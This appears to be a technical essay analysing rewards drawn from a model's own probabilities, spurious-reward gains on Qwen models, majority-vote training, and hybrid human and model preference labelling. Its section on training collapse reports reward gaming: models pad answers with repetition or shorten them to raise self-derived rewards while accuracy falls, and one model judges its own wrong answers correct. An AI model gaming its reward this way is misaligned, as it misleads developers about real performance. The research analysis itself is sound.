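| Total | | | 1.95 | −0.36 |

The totals differ by 2.31, the value of the first position. This holds for any answer. By the definition of π, each logit equals α log π(a|s) + V(s), so each token's reward is α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). When these rewards are added up, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes to

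r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect a comparison of two answers.

Only the total reward is well defined. Adding 10 to both logits after "No" lowers the reward for "No" by 10 and raises the reward for "problem" by 10, but it leaves every probability unchanged, so next-token training doesn't determine this offset.

A reward based on a single model's probabilities keeps biases that would cancel in a log-ratio of two models that share them. For example, a correct answer in unusual words gets a lower reward than the same answer in common words, because it is less probable.

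### What the theorems assume

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about this reward. Both assume that the training text comes from an expert who is optimal for the true reward, apart from the variety described above. Such an expert writes each answer with probability proportional to exp(true reward/α), so the best answer is also the most common.

People don't always write that way. In the earlier example, the misconception has a probability of 0.5, the vague right answer 0.3 and the clear one 0.2, so the endogenous reward ranks the three answers in exactly the wrong order.

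The first theorem bounds the error in the endogenous reward's predictions of the probability that one answer is preferred to another. If answers are H tokens long and the model's log-probabilities differ from the expert's by at most ε for any token in any context, the error is at most αHε/2. For answers of 500 tokens and α = 1, this guarantees an error below 10 percentage points only if ε is under 0.0004, which means that every token's probability is within 0.04% of the expert's. A real model is unlikely to come that close, since ε also covers tokens that hardly ever occur.

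The second theorem limits how far a model's true reward can fall below the expert's. For the original model, the limit grows with H²ε, because an early mistake leads the model into unfamiliar text, where it makes more mistakes. After reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward, the limit grows only with Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, the limits are 10 and 0.1 out of a maximum total reward of 100. These are upper limits on the shortfall, so they don't prove that training improves any particular model.

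The second theorem also assumes that training maximises only the endogenous reward, which produces a model that always gives the original model's most probable answer. If training also rewarded variety, with the same weight as in the expert's objective, the optimum would be the original model. The better limit therefore comes entirely from removing variety from the model's answers.

Li and colleagues argue that a second round of training, using a reward extracted from the trained model, would not improve the model further because it is already optimal for its own reward. They report no experiment testing this. The argument is correct for a model that always gives the same answer, but their training included a KL penalty, which changes the result.

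### Sharpening

With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimum is the tilted distribution. If the same model supplies both the reward and the reference probabilities, then

π_tilt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp([α log π_ref(y|x) + V(x)]/β) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". V(x) cancels because it depends only on the prompt. Training thus raises the model's own probabilities to a power greater than 1, which researchers call sharpening.

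The table applies this formula to the misconception question and to a sum for which the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time.

| Probability of a right answer | Original model | α/β = 1 (power 2) | α/β = 4 (power 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

Sharpening never changes the order of the answers and adds no outside information. It improves the sum because the model's most probable answer was already right.

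Li and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01. With α = 1, the exponent would be 101, which would leave almost nothing but the most probable answer, though real training stops well short of this optimum. If the trained model supplied both the new reward and the new reference, a second round would square the exponent, for example from 2 to 4. With a penalty, a second round therefore changes the model, but it still adds no information about what people want.

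### The effect of length

Every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total log-probability of −6.9, while fifty tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a total of −17.8. The shorter answer scores higher, although the model gave each of its tokens a lower probability.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues give later tokens less weight instead of dividing the reward by the number of tokens, reasoning that earlier tokens influence what follows. For mathematics training, each token counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. For RM-Bench, the factor is 0.93 and the weight never falls below 0.03. The next table applies these weights to the log-probabilities and omits the values V. The last row shows ordinary averaging for comparison.

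| Calculation | Ten tokens at 0.5 | Fifty tokens at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Weights for mathematics | −5.6 | −6.6 |
| Weights for RM-Bench | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Average per token | −0.69 | −0.36 |

The weights remove most of the penalty for length, and the RM-Bench weights reverse the order. But they also make the reward depend mainly on how an answer begins. With the mathematics weights, the first 60 tokens account for 95% of the total weight. The last token of a 300-token solution has a weight of about 0.0000002, so the final result hardly affects the reward.

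Unequal weights also stop the values from cancelling. In the two-token example, the weighted total with a factor of 0.95 is 1.80, but adding 10 to both logits after "No" lowers it to 1.30 without changing any probability. The reward that Li and colleagues tested is therefore not quite the one in their theorems.

### Results on reward benchmarks

Li and colleagues extracted a reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model detects small errors and ignores style. The table compares this reward with the best of the trained reward models they list and with the same Qwen model prompted to assess whether an answer is good.

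| Reward | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Probability of "Yes" when prompted | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward beats Skywork's model by 15 points in chat but trails it in the other three categories. Their overall scores may not be comparable. Skywork's reported 70.1 is the average of its four category scores, but the endogenous reward's category scores average 71.5, not the reported 70.2. Perhaps Li and colleagues weighted their own results by the number of prompts in each category. Trained reward models have since scored much higher, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reaching 92.8.

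Using an "Instruct" model also complicates the claim that next-token training alone produces a good reward. Developers usually tune such models on preference comparisons as well as example answers, so the model's probabilities may already reflect preference labels.

Adding an instruction to the prompt changes the endogenous reward. Li and colleagues tested this on preferences that Cheng and colleagues had simulated with ChatGPT for four fields. With an academic instruction, the intended answer received the higher reward in 76.9% of academic pairs but only 52.6% of entertainment pairs. With an entertainment instruction, it did so in 30.4% of academic pairs and 72.1% of entertainment pairs. The test is favourable to the method because ChatGPT wrote the answers under the same kind of instruction, and an answer becomes more probable when the prompt includes the instruction that produced it.

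### Gains in mathematics and the missing control

To test whether the reward can improve a model, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with a fixed copy of the same model supplying the reward. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, to 10.7 points on Minerva. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the score rose from 63.0 to 67.4.

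But this model also improves when the reward contains no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO on several rewards, some deliberately useless. The random reward was a coin toss for each answer. The incorrect reward was given only to answers that matched a wrong answer the model often gave.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, from 49.4 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
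| Majority vote of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus brought the model to 70.8, above the 67.4 that Li and colleagues reached with the endogenous reward. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training problems and settings, but it shows that a gain on this model is weak evidence that a reward is informative. Li and colleagues report neither a run with random rewards nor one on a model from another family, so we can't tell whether their gain came from information in the endogenous reward.

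Another problem is that the two groups measured the same untrained model at 49.4 and 63.0 on MATH-500, a difference three times the gain from the endogenous reward. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, which Li and colleagues used, substantially lowers the scores of the untrained models. Part of the gain from training may therefore come from undoing the template's effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

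Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of which tested confidence rewards, and found that most of the seven understated the models' scores before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the correctly evaluated original model.

### Why useless rewards can help

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on any of the weak or useless rewards raised that share to about 90% or more of solutions. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, and useless rewards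 generally didn't improve Llama and OLMo models.

It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a habit, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so they should push in no particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is GRPO's limit on each update, which PPO also uses. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining once it reaches 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can never reach the limit because no probability exceeds 1. The limit may therefore favour what the model already does. When the researchers removed it, training on random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

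Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that Qwen's training data included many of the problems. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models. Another study in the same review argues that the limit's effect is too small to matter and finds gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that random rewards under the limit mostly change the model's entropy, and that this can't replace an informative reward.

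The most recent evidence suggests the effect is less specific to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, both with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The prompt can evidently elicit useful behaviour that the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question.

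### Confidence and majority votes

Several other methods get a reward from the model they train, usually for mathematics problems without known answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards.

| Reward | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty (used in Intuitor) | Average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution |
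| Negative entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token distributions |
| Average log-probability | Log-probability of the answer, divided by its length |
| Probability | Product of the token probabilities |
| Majority vote (used in TTRL) | 1 if the final answer is the most common among several samples, otherwise 0 |

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to a vocabulary of four tokens. The self-certainty is 0.43 and the entropy is 0.94. For the flatter distribution 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, self-certainty falls to 0.12 and entropy rises to 1.28. Rewarding either high self-certainty or low entropy therefore favors confident predictions. Apart from the prompt's term and the factor α, the average log-probability of an answer equals its endogenous reward divided by the answer's length.

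A majority vote combines the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same result. Suppose a model gives thirty correct solutions a probability of 2% each and one wrong solution a probability of 10%, while its other wrong solutions are all rare and reach different results. The correct result has a total probability of 60% and wins the vote. Raising the solution probabilities to the fifth power and renormalising would instead give the 10% solution about 99% of the probability. Voting only works when a program can recognise that two results are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays.

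In TTRL, the model answers each problem several times and GRPO rewards the answers that agree with the majority. If that majority has a share p of the probability, the optimum for a KL penalty of strength β is

p exp(1/β) / [p exp(1/β) + 1 − p].

With p = 0.4 and β = 1, the majority answer's share rises to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. He et al. prove that the share converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes progress. In a test on four single problems, the probabilities of the leading answers rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The model became almost certain of these answers without any new evidence that they were right.

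Early gains can still be large. When He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, training on majority votes at first matched or exceeded training on the correct answers across three competition benchmarks. But when Shao et al. tried TTRL on ten models, it consistently improved Qwen models and often didn't improve others, much as their useless rewards had done.

### When training collapses

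The gains didn't last. As He and colleagues continued training, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. The probability reward produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Negative entropy and average log-probability led to repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so padding an answer with it raises the average.

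Part of the instability comes from computing the reward with the model in training instead of a fixed copy. If the reward is the unaveraged log-probability, the reference model stays fixed, and each round reaches its optimum, then the new exponent is α/β times the old one, plus 1. At α/β = 0.5, the exponent converges to 2. If α/β is 1 or more, it grows without limit and all the probability concentrates on one answer. Li and colleagues avoided this feedback by using a fixed copy, though their small KL penalty still allows extreme sharpening.

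He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding average log-probability. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training on problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. The model may have become more decisive in general, which helps when the answer it already favors is right.

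Runs on small training sets of 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. Consistent with this, the model trained on 32 problems moved 0.057 nats from its starting point, about half as far as the model trained on 512. Training on the 40 problems of a test set, without their answers, also improved scores without a collapse. Training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong still improved scores on other tests so, as with the coin toss, a gain doesn't show that the rewards were correct.

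The starting model also affects how soon training collapses. With majority voting, fewer than 1% of the rewards for Llama-3.1-8B were accurate by about step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. propose using the time to collapse to test whether a model is worth training. The test needs no correct answers and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs.

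A model's check of its own work can be more informative than its confidence. He and colleagues trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The reward came from prompting the same model to judge whether each expression was right, which worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Around step 200, the model began to produce wrong expressions that it judged correct, but the accuracy of its judgments later recovered. Li and colleagues consider this kind of check a special case of the endogenous reward, in which the prompt contains the finished answer and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes". A check can add information because verifying an expression is easier than finding one. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the version tuned to follow instructions learned with both and rose from about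 60% to over 80% correct.

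## Combining human labels with model-derived rewards

A human label adds less information when a model can already predict it. Suppose a judge model gives answer A a 50% chance of being better than answer B, and a rater who is right 80% of the time then picks A. The chance rises to 80%. If the judge had started at 95%, a vote for A would have raised the chance to 99%, and a vote for B would have lowered it only to 83%. Neither vote would have changed the developer's preference for A. This assumes that the judge's 95% is accurate. Labels are much more useful where the judge is confident and wrong, but developers can't identify those cases from the judge's probabilities alone.

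### What can reach a model without labels

Let Z be what a group of people wants, D everything a model has received (its training text, its labels and its prompt), and R any reward computed from that model. R can depend on Z only through D. A basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; D),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Having the model judge a million more pairs leaves the right-hand side unchanged. If a hospital adopts a new rule this morning about which test results its staff may share by email, no reward computed from last year's model can contain the rule.

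The usual reply is that D is enormous. Pretraining text includes product reviews, advice columns and arguments about manners, so a model may already encode much of what people want. The endogenous reward relies on this information. Labels would then mostly select which parts of it to apply, and a few might be enough. The hospital could also write its rule into the judge's prompt without collecting any comparisons. The inequality holds in either case, so the disagreement is about how much of Z is already in D and whether a given method can extract it.

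### Choosing which pairs people label

Label routing sends each pair of responses to either a person or a model for labelling, as in Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences*. The simplest rule assigns pairs by subject, as in Constitutional AI, where people labelled helpfulness and a model labelled harmlessness.

A better rule would send people the pairs where their labels improve most on the model's. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this improvement for Skywork AI by relabelling comparisons their annotators had already checked. The table shows how often each method agreed with the original labels.

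| Method of relabelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without help from models | 81% | 76% |
| Models shown similar human-labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

About three quarters of the pairs in the data are objective, and the rest are subjective. If a developer can afford human labels for only a quarter of all pairs, overall agreement is 75.3% when people label the subjective quarter, compared with 73.9% when they label a random quarter. Models alone would reach 72.0%. These figures probably understate what unaided people can do, because the annotators had used search engines and language models to make the original labels.

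Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had people label objective and uncontroversial pairs first, and discarded pairs that an annotator couldn't decide on. This gives cleaner labels, but it also removes many of the cases where models have the least information about people's preferences.

Another rule is to collect human labels only where models are uncertain. But a probability near 50% may mean either that the model lacks knowledge or that people are evenly divided, and one more label helps little if people are divided. The rule can also miss cases where models agree with one another but are wrong. When Liu and colleagues used two older reward models together to find mislabelled pairs, people agreed that the label should be reversed only 60% of the time.

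Their own pipeline does look for uncertainty, but it sends the pairs it finds to model judges. It uses human labels to find where the reward model fails, then retrieves similar unchecked pairs for the judges to label. For each human-checked pair, let p be the probability that the current reward model gives to the human choice. The pipeline retrieves eight similar pairs if p is 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p is higher. For example, it retrieves four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.

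### Expanding a human-checked seed

Liu and colleagues started from 40 million comparisons in public datasets, most of them written or labelled by models. In each of eight rounds, they tested the reward model against human-checked pairs and retrieved new pairs similar to those it got wrong. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked examples in the prompt, and the researchers retrained the reward model. They then filtered the millions of remaining pairs using the best reward model so far and another trained only on human-checked pairs. The final dataset has 26 million pairs.

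The next table gives the reward model's average score on six benchmarks after the eighth round and before the second stage. In the runs without human guidance, the judges received no human-labelled examples.

| Treatment of the collected pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| Original labels kept | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 74.2 |
| The same, with rejected labels reversed | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
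| The same, with rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points when the researchers only filtered labels and 8.5 points when they also reversed the rejected ones. The larger gain makes sense, because reversing a label helps only if the label was wrong. When people checked the second stage, they agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the two reward models trained with human guidance.

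These runs compare results with and without human guidance, so they don't show how much each extra thousand labels adds. With guidance and reversal, the score rose from 73.0 to 77.0 in the first round and reached 83.0 by the eighth, but each round added both human and automated labels.

The help annotators receive matters at least as much as their involvement. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that scored 71.0 and had the same annotators check more pairs under three conditions.

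| What annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a model's notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The three conditions used different sets of pairs, which alone could produce a difference of up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling may be chance. Most of the benefit came from people who could look things up, as expected when so many questions were about facts and code.

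### What the labels cost

Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a total cost of $8,000 to $80,000. These labels make up under half a percent of the final dataset. The cost was low partly because some of the researchers labelled pairs themselves without pay.

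They also suggest how to spend $50,000, assuming a human label costs $0.50, a guided model label $0.05 and an automatic check $0.01. Their plan includes 50,000 human labels, 500,000 model labels and several million automatic checks, but the human and model labels alone use the whole budget. Halving the model labels to 250,000 would free $12,500, enough for 1.25 million checks.

Model labels can be much cheaper still when one call covers many items. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) paid just over $500 for 14,700 calls to GPT-5.5, each of which labelled about 150 facts as private or shareable. That is about 3.4 cents per call, or 0.02 cents per fact.

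### Making new comparisons from old ones

A developer with only 1,000 human comparisons can also make artificial ones, usually by having a language model write new answers and a judge or reward model label them. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, work with embeddings instead of generating new answers. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each answer internally.

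The LENS method trains a small network called a variational autoencoder to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct it. It then adds a little random noise to the compressed version and decodes the result into a new embedding. LENS pairs versions of preferred answers with versions of rejected ones, and trains a small reward network on both the real and artificial pairs. No one reads or labels the new pairs. Each keeps the label of the pair it came from, on the assumption that a slightly altered good answer is still better than a slightly altered bad one.

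Tao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the reward gap in an artificial pair is smaller than in the original pair by at most a term proportional to σ√d plus a term for reconstruction error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of compressed dimensions. Their best setting had σ = 0.1 and d = 16, so σ√d was 0.4. The reward model did worse with σ = 1.

Each reward model being compared picked the best of 16 answers, and an existing Skywork reward model scored the picks. The text columns show results from ordinary fine-tuning on newly written answers labelled by another reward model.

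| Size of the training set | HH-RLHF, text | HH-RLHF, LENS | TL;DR, text | TL;DR, LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original pairs | 1.49 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Twice as many | 1.57 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| Four times | 1.78 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| Eight times | 1.93 | 2.20 | 1.23 | 1.48 |

LENS also took 0.4 hours in total on one graphics processor at the largest size, compared with 5.2 hours for text. But artificial pairs did not make up for having fewer human ones. With 100 human comparisons, fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, while 1,000 human comparisons without expansion reached 1.43. Expansion still helped at every size tested, up to 50,000 original pairs.

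The inequality above implies that the new pairs can't contain any further information about what raters want. They help by teaching the small network to give similar answers similar rewards, which is usually right. It is wrong when a tiny change determines which answer is better, as when one wrong word makes a sentence about physics false. The evaluation can't show how well the method captures human preferences, because the final scores came from a reward model rather than people.

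### One set of annotations, used in two ways

The designs above use human judgements to train a reward model's weights, but the judgements can also go in a judge's prompt. Tamber and colleagues compared the two approaches using annotations about privacy, where people's expectations help define the right answer. Their scenarios involve AI agents that read someone's files and then send a message. In one, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer the names, family sizes and registration numbers of households that need food. One version of the email contains only those details, and another adds medical notes on the families' malnutrition.

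The dataset has 1,350 such pairs and 3,516 annotations from 599 people, whom the researchers paid £10 an hour. Annotators marked whether each message leaked private information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better message and explained why. After answering, they saw a model's neutral list of the differences and could revise their answer. Two annotators chose the same message 78% of the time.

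The researchers turned the annotations into two rewards. For the first, they used a judge model without further training. It reads the annotations on a scenario's two existing messages, then compares new messages for that scenario. For the second, they trained the same kind of model to predict people's preferences and leak labels across all the training scenarios. It then compares new messages without seeing any annotations. On held-out scenarios, it predicted the preferred message 77% to 83% of the time, up from 43% to 52% before training.

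Tamber and colleagues then used each reward to train three small agents. They also tried CI-RL, an earlier method that uses no human labels and rewards or penalises the presence of strings that GPT-4 listed. A message is clean if it neither leaks nor omits anything.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B, clean | Qwen3-8B, clean | Nemotron 4B, clean | Nemotron 4B, leaks | Nemotron 4B, omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
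| None | 18.9% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 56.1% | 53.4% |
| String matching | 24.1% | 25.7% | 21.9% | 38.3% | 61.5% |
| Trained reward model | 25.8% | 18.4% | 26.1% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Judge with annotations | 27.3% | 28.1% | 32.6% | 28.6% | 51.2% |

The judge with annotations did best for all three agents. Without annotations, the same untrained judge made the agents worse. Each training scenario had only about 2.5 annotations on average, so these results fit the view that a few human remarks can bring out knowledge a model already has.

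However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the prompt rather than the weights. The researchers left the omission labels and written explanations out of the reward model's training, so it learned mainly about leaks. The agents trained with it leaked less partly because they left out more of what the recipient needed, and for Qwen3-8B the reward model did worse than string matching. The judges that scored the final messages also read human annotations, so the scores may favour agents trained with a similar judge.

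The trained reward model can score scenarios that no one has annotated, so a developer could keep using it on new prompts, whereas the judge needs fresh annotations for every training scenario. An agent trained with the judge needs no annotations when someone uses it. On PrivacyLens, an outside benchmark, leaks fell by 2.1, 2.4 and 11.0 points for the three agents trained with the judge. Tamber and colleagues didn't run the other agents on outside benchmarks, so we don't know which reward teaches norms that carry over better.

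### Facts, values, new rules and taste

Human labels are least necessary for judging checkable facts. Liu and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter reward model with a panel of the language models they had used as judges. The reward model was slightly better at predicting people's votes, but the panel was clearly better at recognising correct answers.

| Test | Source of the right answer | Reward model | Panel of judges |
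|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | Known solutions | 83.4 | 89.6 |
| JudgeBench | Known solutions | 80.0 | 87.8 |

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks with objective measures and human feedback for tasks that involve values or subtle context.

Evidence on privacy supports both sides. When Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the facts for another benchmark, it marked a worker's attendance record "since becoming sober" as necessary to mention in a performance review. Many people would object to that. But on 60 messages that the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-5.5 without annotations matched their leak labels about as well as the majority of paid annotators did (kappa 0.59 and 0.62). Giving it annotations on the other message in each pair raised its kappa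 to 0.67. Three other models started at 0.33 to 0.44 and also improved with annotations. A strong model can evidently identify much of what these researchers consider private, though 60 messages is a small sample and the researchers are not representative of the public.

Averages also hide the people a model represents badly, such as those with traditional values in Zhang and colleagues' survey. A rule adopted today or one person's taste in prose is even harder to predict, since the training text may contain nothing about it. Someone has to supply that information, but a written rule or a few examples in a prompt may work as well as thousands of comparisons.

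### What developers disclose

In 2025, developers reported quite different mixtures of human and model labelling. NVIDIA's raters labelled HelpSteer3 without language models, while Liu and colleagues let annotators consult GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and others, as long as a person made the final decision. Liu and colleagues also produced automated labels, at first with general chat models and later also with models that could search the web, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They found that models with such tools were more efficient than people at mathematics, programming and fact-checking, but did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic labelling.

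OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't give the weights of the rewards it combined. The Skywork reward model was built from public data, about three quarters of it objective, so its figures are a poor guide to the share of human labels used to train a commercial chatbot.
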